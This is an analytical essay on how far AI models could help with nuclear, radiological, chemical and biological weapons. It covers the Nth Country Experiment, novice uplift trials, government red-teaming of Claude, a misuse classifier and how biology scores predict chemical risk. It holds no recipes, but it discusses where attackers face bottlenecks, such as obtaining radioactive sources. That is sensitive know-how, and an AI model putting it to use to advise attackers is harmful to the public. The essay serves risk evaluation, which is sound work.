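In the 1960s, American analysts called whichever state would next acquire nuclear weapons the "Nth country". In spring 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as that country's weapon designers. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular job at the laboratory. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has released the laboratory's 1967 summary of the project and related papers.

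The physicists had to produce a "credible" weapon design with a militarily significant yield, using only public literature. Livermore gave them unclassified computing and technical support and told them to avoid contact with secret information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because in person they might have learned from an expert's facial expression that they were on the right track.

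Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it lasted until April 1967 and took three person-years. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965. The test at the end was hypothetical because nobody built the device. The physicists had chosen the harder of the two bomb types the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that an Nth country's government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

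The physicists concluded that their design was credible without a real test, though they saw no way to design a thermonuclear weapon without one. A State Department notice described the design as "workable". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary, told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

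Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that anyone has shown the physicists' design would work. Wellerstein cites the reviewers' critique, in which Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspects the yield would be a few kilotons at most.

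Papers released since Wellerstein wrote settle part of this. Frank called the experiment a success when he introduced the official briefings on it, so the physicists were not alone in that view. But the Department of Energy has blacked out the technical findings, and "success" could mean anything from a reasonable design to a reliable one. The experiment is good evidence that capable physicists could make substantial progress on a bomb design using public sources, but much weaker evidence that their bomb would have worked as predicted.

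The physicists were not typical, either. When someone at one of the briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, came close to the opposite view. They studied the history of nuclear weapons and interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. They concluded that designing these weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people hold but documents don't capture. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted it back would have to repeat much of the original learning.

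*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article published that same year, summarised the evidence. Physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the weapon itself to be easy to build once they had the material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Decades later, designers insisted that even the most powerful simulations did not replace human judgment, and the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

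Much of the argument depends on what happened when others tried to copy or build on existing work. Dennis covers some of the same history and adds the last two cases in the table.

| Case | What the newcomers had | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, from 1945 | A detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs | Took four years, slightly longer than the Americans | Had to build a nuclear industry after a devastating war |
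| Britain, from the late 1940s | Scientists who had worked on the original | Took longer than the Americans and ended with a different design | The United States cut off its help in 1946 |
| Livermore, from 1952 | All the written knowledge of Los Alamos | Its first two tests failed | Tried new kinds of design and new materials |
| Pakistan, from 1982 | Chinese blueprints and enriched uranium for two bombs, according to press reports | Little apparent gain in speed | Rests on news reports about a secret programme |

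The Soviet case is the best known, but the difficulty of design can't be separated there from the difficulty of making plutonium. Livermore's failure is stronger evidence because its designers already had the documents and the money, and their country made fissile material. If the reports are right, Pakistan comes closest to a case in which someone else supplied both the material and the plans, and it still had to learn how to build the weapon.

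None of these cases shows that a lack of tacit knowledge stops a determined government. Dennis calls this lack a "show slower", which makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that their findings do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they say that South Africa did this to some extent.

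The experiment and the 1995 argument therefore conflict less than they appear to. Livermore's physicists produced a design on paper, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mostly about building weapons and knowing that they will work. Frank told officials both that the experiment had succeeded and that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on than stolen blueprints.

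### What this means for a language model

The Nth Country Experiment is the more worrying of the two for anyone assessing a model. Much of the physicists' work was finding public documents, noticing which ones mattered and combining them. A language model trained on a large share of the world's public text should be good at that, and could plausibly cut the three person-years considerably.

That saving would be small compared with the rest of the programme. The summary includes a cost estimate for an imaginary country's weapons complex, in which plutonium production is the main expense. The plants would cost about $60 million in the money of the time and employ several hundred people. They would do more than three person-years of work every week, so even a model that did all the design work instantly would save less than a week of their labour. Design would be a larger share of the work for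 a small group with stolen material, but few groups have physicists as good as Livermore's to check the model's answers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge, in a passage that Physics Today quotes, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". For an AI model, their argument also applies to knowledge that is written down but classified, because neither kind appears in public training text. Biologists write down much of their practical know-how in methods sections, manuals and online discussions, and a model can learn from all of it. Weapons laboratories keep theirs secret, so a model that scores well on the practical tricks of a virology laboratory has had no similar chance to learn those of a weapons laboratory.

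Know-how can also stop being tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that once depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and now runs on a machine anyone can buy. This happened because thousands of laboratories wanted the same technique. Nuclear weapons have no comparable market, so there is less reason to expect the skills for making them to be built into products or written down in text a model could learn from.

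### Why outsiders cannot run the full test

Secrecy also limits the people who test models. Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if they used only public sources. Livermore gave its young physicists security clearances because the law would treat their own ideas as secret. The same law could apply to an outside evaluator who wrote a realistic design question with a correct answer, and an evaluator without classified knowledge often couldn't tell whether a model's answer was right.

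Even a list of useful public sources can be sensitive. In the papers the National Security Archive published in 2025, the Department of Energy had withheld the physicists' entire bibliography of open literature, which was almost sixty years old. A thorough public benchmark would pose much the same problem, because its questions and answers would show which facts matter.

Companies can still test models with unclassified questions, as OpenAI (2024) did for the system card of o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied both question sets. On the first, which covered nuclear knowledge in context, o1 outperformed the older GPT-4o by 20%. The second had 87 multiple-choice questions that required expert and tacit knowledge, and OpenAI reports that o1 scored 70%.

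The card refers to nine topics, but OpenAI names ten. Two of them, enrichment technology and improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a nuclear weapon. The others include radiation exposure, sabotage and ways of obtaining radioactive sources. If the questions were spread evenly, a model could get every question on those two topics wrong and still score 80%. A score of 70% is therefore very weak evidence about nuclear weapons capability in particular.

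OpenAI judged that o1, with its safety measures in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI said that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require work with the US Department of Energy. Four months later, it moved nuclear and radiological risk into the Research Categories of its revised framework.

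The lack of a nuclear result in a newer model card may only mean that the developer could not run the test. If a biology result is missing, it can be fair to assume that the developer looked and found nothing, because developers publish the biology tests.

### Government testing of Claude

The US government can run nuclear tests on AI models that a company cannot. Since April 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

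This arrangement solves the scoring problem, because the testers know the right answers and may discuss them with each other. But the public learns little, because the findings have stayed secret. Silence would be reassuring only if the government were likely to announce a dangerous result. As an invented example, if officials would keep a dangerous finding secret 99% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time, someone who put the chance of danger at 20% before the tests should raise it only to about 21% on hearing nothing.

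After a year of red-teaming, the partners began building a safeguard. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written in a form it could legally share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, and by August 2025 was running it on part of Claude's traffic.

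The partners checked the classifier on prompts that Anthropic generated for the test, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, leaving only about 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 3 or 4%. Even a 1% rate would matter in ordinary use. If, hypothetically, 100 in a million conversations were real attempts at misuse, the classifier would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag roughly 10,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic did find false alarms in practice, when events in the Middle East led users to discuss news about nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several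 flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless.

The classifier identifies whether a conversation is about something dangerous, so its accuracy does not measure what Claude can do. That accuracy would be much the same if Claude's answers were useless, and it might not change if the model became far more capable. Only the red-teaming was relevant to capability, and nobody outside the partnership can see its results.

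The classifier may exist because the red-teaming found something alarming, but a cautious company would probably build a monitor for such a subject anyway. It also covers only conversations on Anthropic's own service, so it would not affect a government running an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What a biology score can still indicate

A model's biology score is some evidence of how much it could help with nuclear weapons, because the score partly reflects general ability. A model that can read forty papers on a virus and work out which results conflict can probably do the same with papers on metallurgy. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on Hecla's questions fits this, since it most likely came from better general reasoning, which would also help with biology questions. A model that does very badly in biology would probably do badly on nuclear questions too, unless its developer had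 removed biology from its training.

Very little of the specialised knowledge carries over from biological to nuclear weapons. Dennis's incomplete list of what a state needs for a bomb includes physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money and a site for testing. The biology tests cover only a little chemistry from this list. Scores in physics, engineering and programming would be a closer public proxy for a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons than scores in virology.

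The two fields also differ in who would benefit. OpenAI's tests for High are about help to novices, but a novice with no fissile material gains almost nothing from nuclear advice. The more plausible beneficiary is a state programme that already has engineers and a plant, and wants to solve a thousand ordinary problems faster. (The specialists in the Vienna survey likewise expected AI's main nuclear contribution to be in simulation and modelling.)

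For such a programme, Dennis's "show slower" suggests that a model would shorten the work rather than make it possible. That could still matter a lot, because other governments use the time the work takes for diplomacy, sanctions and sabotage. But a test of whether beginners can repair a failed virology experiment doesn't estimate how many months a model would save a team of professional engineers. Neither of OpenAI's thresholds covers this kind of help.

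### Radiological weapons

A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, combines conventional explosives with radioactive material, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) explains. It involves no chain reaction, so its maker needs neither fissile material nor a nuclear weapon design. The main obstacle is obtaining a strong enough radioactive source. Hospitals use such sources to treat cancer and industry uses them to inspect welds, but governments license the owners and require them to secure the sources.

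Laboratory skill has little to do with getting past those controls, because the radioactive material already exists. In 1987, scavengers with no technical training took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, without knowing what was inside, and four people died. The accident shows that releasing radioactive material takes little knowledge once someone has it, and that safety depends heavily on whether the owner has locked it up.

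Three of the ten topics in OpenAI's expert questions for o1 covered acquiring radioactive material, one through legal purchase and two through illicit routes. These topics match the main obstacle better than anything in the biology tests, which concern work that starts once the materials are in the laboratory. The general questions about terrorism that Ackerman and colleagues set aside might also have been a better proxy.

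A model could help an attacker plan or write persuasive messages to a supplier. These are general abilities, so a model trained on little biology might look low-risk on biology tests and still be just as useful to this attacker. A model that leads in virology might add nothing for someone who cannot obtain a radioactive source.

Secrecy is a weaker reason for the lack of tests on radiological weapons than on nuclear weapons, since much of the relevant physics is in ordinary textbooks. It still applies to the security of radioactive sources, which OpenAI listed with nuclear material among the subjects that require the Department of Energy's help.

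Severity probably explains more of the gap. A dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon or a pandemic, and evacuation and cleanup might cause most of the damage. Such an attack could fall well short of the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, though it could more easily exceed the lower threshold in the company's governance framework.

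## Whether uplift measured in biology carries over

Unlike a model's biology score, uplift compares people who have the model with people who don't, so it depends on what people can do without the model and on which step stops them. Even an excellent model can add little if novices mostly succeed with a search engine, and its advice adds nothing if they all fail for lack of a material. Models that score higher in biology tend to score higher in chemistry, but a model that helps novices in a biology laboratory could help them much less, or much more, in a chemistry laboratory.

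### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices doing physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a stocked laboratory, with safety training but no scientific instruction, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

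Three of the five tasks were central to making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that access to language models multiplies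 the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, or more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In cell culture, by contrast, far more people in the internet group succeeded than they had expected. Specialists who design biology experiments could not predict how novices would do without a model, so nobody should be confident about inferring the equivalent figure for chemistry from biology.

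The models beat experts on written tests but helped novices little in the lab. One explanation is that the novices lacked hands-on skill, and participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another is that the models gave bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which reanalysed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 advise more accurately. If so, the same trial might have a different result today, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models even in biology.

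One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says the trial directly covers only one threat model, a novice doing laboratory work. The author still thinks it is informative about many others, partly because benchmark scores seem highly correlated across fields. This is the strongest available argument for applying the result to chemistry, but the trial weakens it. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, yet access to o3 and its rivals gave novices no clear gain in completed laboratory work. If high scores do not predict uplift within biology, a correlation between biology and chemistry scores can't be enough to predict it in chemistry.

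### Trials on computers and on paper

Novices gain much more from models when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues report that they were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

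The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The same odds ratio could mean a different gain in accuracy in another field, because the gain depends on how accurate novices are to begin with. If, as an invented example, novices in another field already answered half the questions correctly, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise them to about 81%, which is only 1.6 times as many right answers.

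The one exception in the study was a long virology problem, on which participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. This result is shaky because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. They had also given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this left models little to add, since nobody had to find the method. If they are right, a model's uplift depends heavily on how much good written guidance people already have.

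The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect for writing instructions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reports that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. It doesn't give the success rates behind this ratio. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in cell culture. The link AISI reports could also arise because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

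The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from several of these trials that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Earlier trials mostly found little uplift even on written tasks. A RAND exercise in 2024 with 15 teams found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model, and OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 100 people found at most a mild effect. Anthropic's small trials in 2025, with eight to ten people in each group, found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The models had improved by then, but the trials differ in too many other ways to show a trend.

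The choice of comparison group can change the measured uplift as much as the choice of model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues used to check model reports, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Either would improve the comparison group's performance and so reduce the measured uplift. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to using them occasionally.

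The *Beam Model Technical Report* compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available. Ten novices with Beam and ten with Kimi K3 were asked to plan the reconstruction of a virus on paper. The report concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't show that, though it can suggest that releasing Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already provides. OpenAI's threshold for High compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so one model could give large uplift by OpenAI's definition and almost none by the Beam report's comparison.

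### One design for all four kinds of weapon

Nearly all of these trials concern biology alone. The main exception is reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The team, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, tested a model before its release with 527 non-experts. Each participant wrote a plan for one chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

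Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. Only the radiological plans passed, and Gupta and colleagues describe them as slightly above the threshold.

| Field | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Experts' estimate that the plan would deliver the weapon | Past plots that got that far | Material uplift |
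|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The nuclear row refers to stealing and smuggling fissile material, because the participants did not plan to build a weapon. Each estimate is the lower of two panel averages, one from scientists and one from specialists in terrorism and security.

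This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether uplift transfers, and the biology result did not predict the radiological one. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains, so a company that tested only biology would have cleared the model and missed the radiological result. Amazon added training and filters for radiological weapons, and the model was below the threshold when retested. Gupta and colleagues conclude that "each domain must be evaluated independently".

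The biology result matched the chemistry result, but only narrowly. Neither field showed material uplift, but chemical plans that participants revised with the model improved on some operational measures and came close to the threshold. Experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level far more often in chemistry than in biology. The model's effect depended on whether participants started from a plan or from nothing, and in at least one field it significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other.

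Some of the differences between fields may come from the trial's design. Gupta and colleagues used only one scenario per field, so the results can't distinguish an easier scenario from a more helpful model. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological groups needed at least one relevant college course, while the nuclear group needed none. The trial also tested reliability separately by comparing experts' estimates with the record of past plots. Only three of 42 radiological plots reached the point of use, against 214 of 387 chemical ones, so the threshold for radiological plans was much lower. The chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological threshold of 7%. The baseline can therefore change the reliability result, though this doesn't affect the finding on material uplift.

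An older trial compared biology and chemistry, the two fields that developers usually combine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its models of that year, describes teams of two who had six hours to plan a biological or a chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Llama model. Meta found no significant uplift overall or for either type of weapon. The biological result predicted the chemical one, but a weak model could easily produce no significant uplift in either field, so the agreement is weak evidence that biological results carry over.

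### No chemistry laboratory trial

Nobody appears to have published a chemical equivalent of the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices work in a physical laboratory with and without a model. AISI tests models on chemistry questions and troubleshooting, where they have been catching up with their performance in biology. But its published uplift figure is for a virus protocol, and it doesn't mention a chemistry trial in its brief account of novices in the laboratory.

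The effort involved may be part of the reason. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR's author considers finding good staff a bigger obstacle than money. A chemistry trial would not need to involve anything dangerous. Hong and colleagues had novices work on a stand-in for the real threat, and chemists could similarly ask novices to make and purify a harmless compound.

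### What a biology result implies for chemistry

Without such a trial, how far a null result in biology applies to chemistry depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, the result would partly carry over, since chemistry also takes manual skill, though of a different kind. If they got bad advice about DNA, the result is almost no evidence about chemistry, where the model would instead need to plan a synthesis route. The result would carry over best if the novices used the models poorly, because people who don't know what to ask about a cell culture probably won't know what to ask about a reaction either. There is some evidence of poor use. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using the same models, and 40% of the model group in the laboratory trial never uploaded a photograph.

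Written guidance from a model could help more or less in chemistry than in biology. If Danzig's contrast between following a chemical recipe and growing bacteria by feel also holds for novices, clear instructions from a model would help more in chemistry, and a null result in biology would understate the chemical risk. But people with only the internet can also find recipes for ordinary reactions, and Zhang's virology problem suggests that a model adds little once someone has the right document. The uplift would then be largest for poorly documented chemical work, where a model has also had the least text to learn from.

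Tolerance for error matters because a novice who can try again needs less help. If a model raised the chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 20%, someone with one attempt would be twice as likely to succeed. Someone with ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time without the model and 89% with it, which is only 1.4 times as often. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, so a model's advice could help more in chemical work where a mistake injures the person or uses up a scarce precursor. Wrong advice would also do more harm there, and the models in that trial gave a lot of it.

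A positive result in biology is easier to interpret if the trial records where the gain came from. The clearest gain in the laboratory trial was in cell culture, which has no counterpart in making a nerve agent. The model group was also more likely to start each task and to get further through it, and that kind of help with planning and reading would probably carry over. If a future trial found that a model doubled the completion rate for the whole sequence of virus tasks, mainly by getting people started, that would be good reason to expect some uplift in chemistry. The size of that uplift would still be unknown, because nobody has measured how often novices complete chemical work without a model.

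All of this concerns novices. Hong and Gupta both excluded people who already have skills and resources, the group that experts in the Vienna survey expected AI to help most.

### The same ratio with different consequences

Even if laboratory trials in each field found the same uplift, the effect on the danger could be very different, because making a weapon also requires materials. In an invented example, a model doubles the chance of passing the laboratory step in two fields, but people can usually get the materials in one and almost never in the other. If these are the only steps and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the other, the overall chance is the product of the two chances.

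| | Materials easy to get | Materials hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of obtaining materials | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Chance of passing the laboratory step, without the model | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of passing the laboratory step, with the model | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overall chance, without the model | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Overall chance, with the model | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| Gain from the model | 0.08 | 0.001 |

The model doubles the overall chance of success in both fields, but if 1,000 people tried in each, it would add 80 successes where materials are easy to get and one where they are hard to get. The two gains would be equally serious only if a success in the second field did 80 times as much harm, which is conceivable when that field is nuclear.

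If the model also helps people obtain materials, the two fields change differently. In the field where the chance of obtaining them was already 0.8, that chance can rise to 1 at most, which makes the overall chance 0.2, or 2.5 times what it was without the model. In the field where it was 0.01, even a modest improvement to 0.05 raises the overall chance to 0.01, ten times what it was. Judged by the ratio, the hard-materials field now looks much worse, but its gain of 0.009 is far below the other field's gain of 0.12. To match the original gain of 0.08, the model would have to raise the chance of obtaining the hard materials from 1% to about 40%. That is hard to imagine for fissile material, but less so for a chemical protected mainly by the questions suppliers ask buyers.

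Forecasters seem to reason similarly about biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. An attack depends on more than laboratory skill, and an outbreak can also start with an accident.

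Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory, so their study would show the same doubling in both columns of the table and miss any help with acquisition. Gupta and colleagues asked participants to plan how they would get their materials, but no one placed any orders, so experts could only estimate whether the plans would work.

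## What a biology result permits anyone to conclude

Without laboratory uplift trials in chemistry, a developer that wants to judge a model's chemical weapons capability usually has to reason from a biology result. People could use that result to add safeguards, decide they are unnecessary, order a chemistry test, or call one model more dangerous than another. These decisions need different amounts of evidence, so a biology score that is good enough for one can be nearly useless for another.

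### Severity and prediction

OpenAI tested biology first because biological threats could do more harm. That justifies the order of testing but doesn't show that the results predict anything about chemistry. Similarly, a hospital that can screen for only one of two diseases might sensibly choose the deadlier one, but a patient who tests negative could still have the other.

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI gives priority to nuclear research because it expects nuclear risks to be of "substantially greater severity." It says this research informs its work on radiological weapons, which it calls a related but distinct risk, but it doesn't propose to judge radiological capability by nuclear results. Doing so would have given the wrong answer in the trial by Gupta and colleagues, where the model gave material uplift for radiological plans but none for nuclear ones.

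If a missed chemical threat would do less damage than a missed biological one, a developer can reasonably accept weaker evidence about chemistry. But the developer still needs some idea of how weak that evidence is.

### When biology is above the threshold

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Before any test, a developer thinks it equally likely that a new model is above or below the chemical threshold. Biology tests come out above their own threshold for 90% of the models that are above the chemical one, and for 30% of the models that are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that a model with a high biology result is above the chemical threshold:

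(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

The same calculation for a low biology result gives 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125.

Whether a 75% probability that a model is above the chemical threshold is high enough to act on depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let k be how many times worse it is to leave a dangerous model unguarded than to put safeguards on a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, safeguards are worth adding when k is greater than (1 − p) ÷ p. At 75%, that means any k above one third. A developer would add them even if it thought needless safeguards were twice as bad as leaving a dangerous model unguarded, which hardly anyone believes.

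A biology result therefore only has to provide some evidence about chemical capability to justify extending safeguards to chemistry, as long as the safeguards are not too burdensome.

The biology verdict may itself be a precaution. OpenAI's *chatgpt agent*, the system card for a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, reports that the company treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Such caution makes a High verdict weaker evidence about chemistry. If, in the invented example, the developer labelled 60% of the chemically harmless models High instead of 30%, the probability that a model rated High is chemically harmful would be 60% instead of 75%. Adding safeguards would still make sense, but citing the verdict as a finding about chemical capability would overstate what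 the developer knows.

### When biology is below the threshold

It is much harder to justify clearing a model for chemistry because its biology result is low. In the example, one in eight models with a low biology result is above the chemical threshold. At that 12.5% probability, the same rule justifies skipping chemical safeguards only if a missed threat is less than seven times as bad as needless safeguards.

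Under OpenAI's rules, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews test results, may conclude that a model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action if the automated tests stay below their thresholds. The category covers both biology and chemistry, but the decision about chemistry would rest on biology tests alone. OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, so a low biology score leaves some doubt even about biology.

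The conclusion also depends on the developer's prior beliefs and on whether the model learned biology in the usual way. Suppose the developer filtered biology out of the training data, and now only 40% of models above the chemical threshold also score above the biology threshold, compared with 10% of other models. All the figures in the table follow from these invented rates.

| Biology in the training data | Chance of being above the chemical threshold, before testing | After a high biology result | After a low biology result |
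|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 10% | 25% | 2% |
| Ordinary amount | 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary amount | 90% | 96% | 56% |
| Filtered | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Filtered | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Filtered | 90% | 97% | 86% |

With ordinary training, a low biology result is reassuring about a small model that probably wasn't dangerous anyway. It is far less reassuring about a flagship that the developer already suspected was dangerous, and accurate assessment matters most for flagships.

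Filtering biology out of a model's training data makes a low biology result very weak evidence that the model is not dangerous in chemistry. If the chance of chemical danger starts at 50%, a low result reduces it only to 40%, but a developer still using the rates from before filtering would put it at 12.5%. A high result becomes slightly stronger evidence of chemical danger, since a model that does well in biology after training on little of it is probably very capable in general.

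A broader biology test would be more informative about chemical and nuclear capability, because some stages of making a weapon are more alike across fields than laboratory work is. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes biological evaluations that cover five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests of whether a model can order materials online. The tests behind the verdict on GPT-6 Astra are narrower, so a low score on the 2025 set would have been better evidence about its chemical capability.

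### When biology scores are rising

Rising biology scores are enough reason to test a model on chemistry. If its chemistry turns out not to have improved, the only loss is an unnecessary test. Scores in the two fields therefore don't have to track each other closely, as long as both tend to rise with general ability.

OpenAI's specialised model for biology and drug development improved by about 21 points in both medicinal chemistry and genomic data analysis from one version to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and 37.7% in analysing genomic data, up from 16.7%. The figures are OpenAI's own, taken at the highest reasoning budget it tried, and medicinal chemistry is closer to biology than most chemistry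 is.

A rising biology score gives early warning of chemical capability only if it rises before the chemistry score. The Rosalind results can't show whether it does, because OpenAI measured both at once. The UK AI Security Institute found that models' chemistry has been catching up with their biology, which suggests that biology led for a while.

Flat biology scores are not a safe reason to delay chemistry tests. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, extended reasoning raised chemistry scores much more than biology scores. Two of OpenAI's four biology tests for High may also be saturated, so scores on them could stay level while chemistry capability improved. A sensible schedule would therefore require a chemistry test after any large change in a model, including a jump in its biology scores.

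### When one model beats another in biology

For a regulator or customer who wants to know which of two models is more dangerous in chemistry, the biology ranking is a fair guide if the gap is large. In the scores that Shanghai AI Lab published for the multiple-choice test WMDP, the higher scorer in biology was also the higher scorer in chemistry in 180 of 208 comparisons, excluding two ties. The ranking held in 144 of the 153 comparisons where the biology gap was at least two points, but in only 36 of the 55 where it was smaller, which is not much better than chance.

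Close scores are hard to interpret partly because of chance. A model that gets 85% right on a test of 1,273 questions has a standard error of about one point, so two equally good models could easily differ by that much. Competing flagship models are often this close, and their order in biology is then very weak evidence about their order in chemistry.

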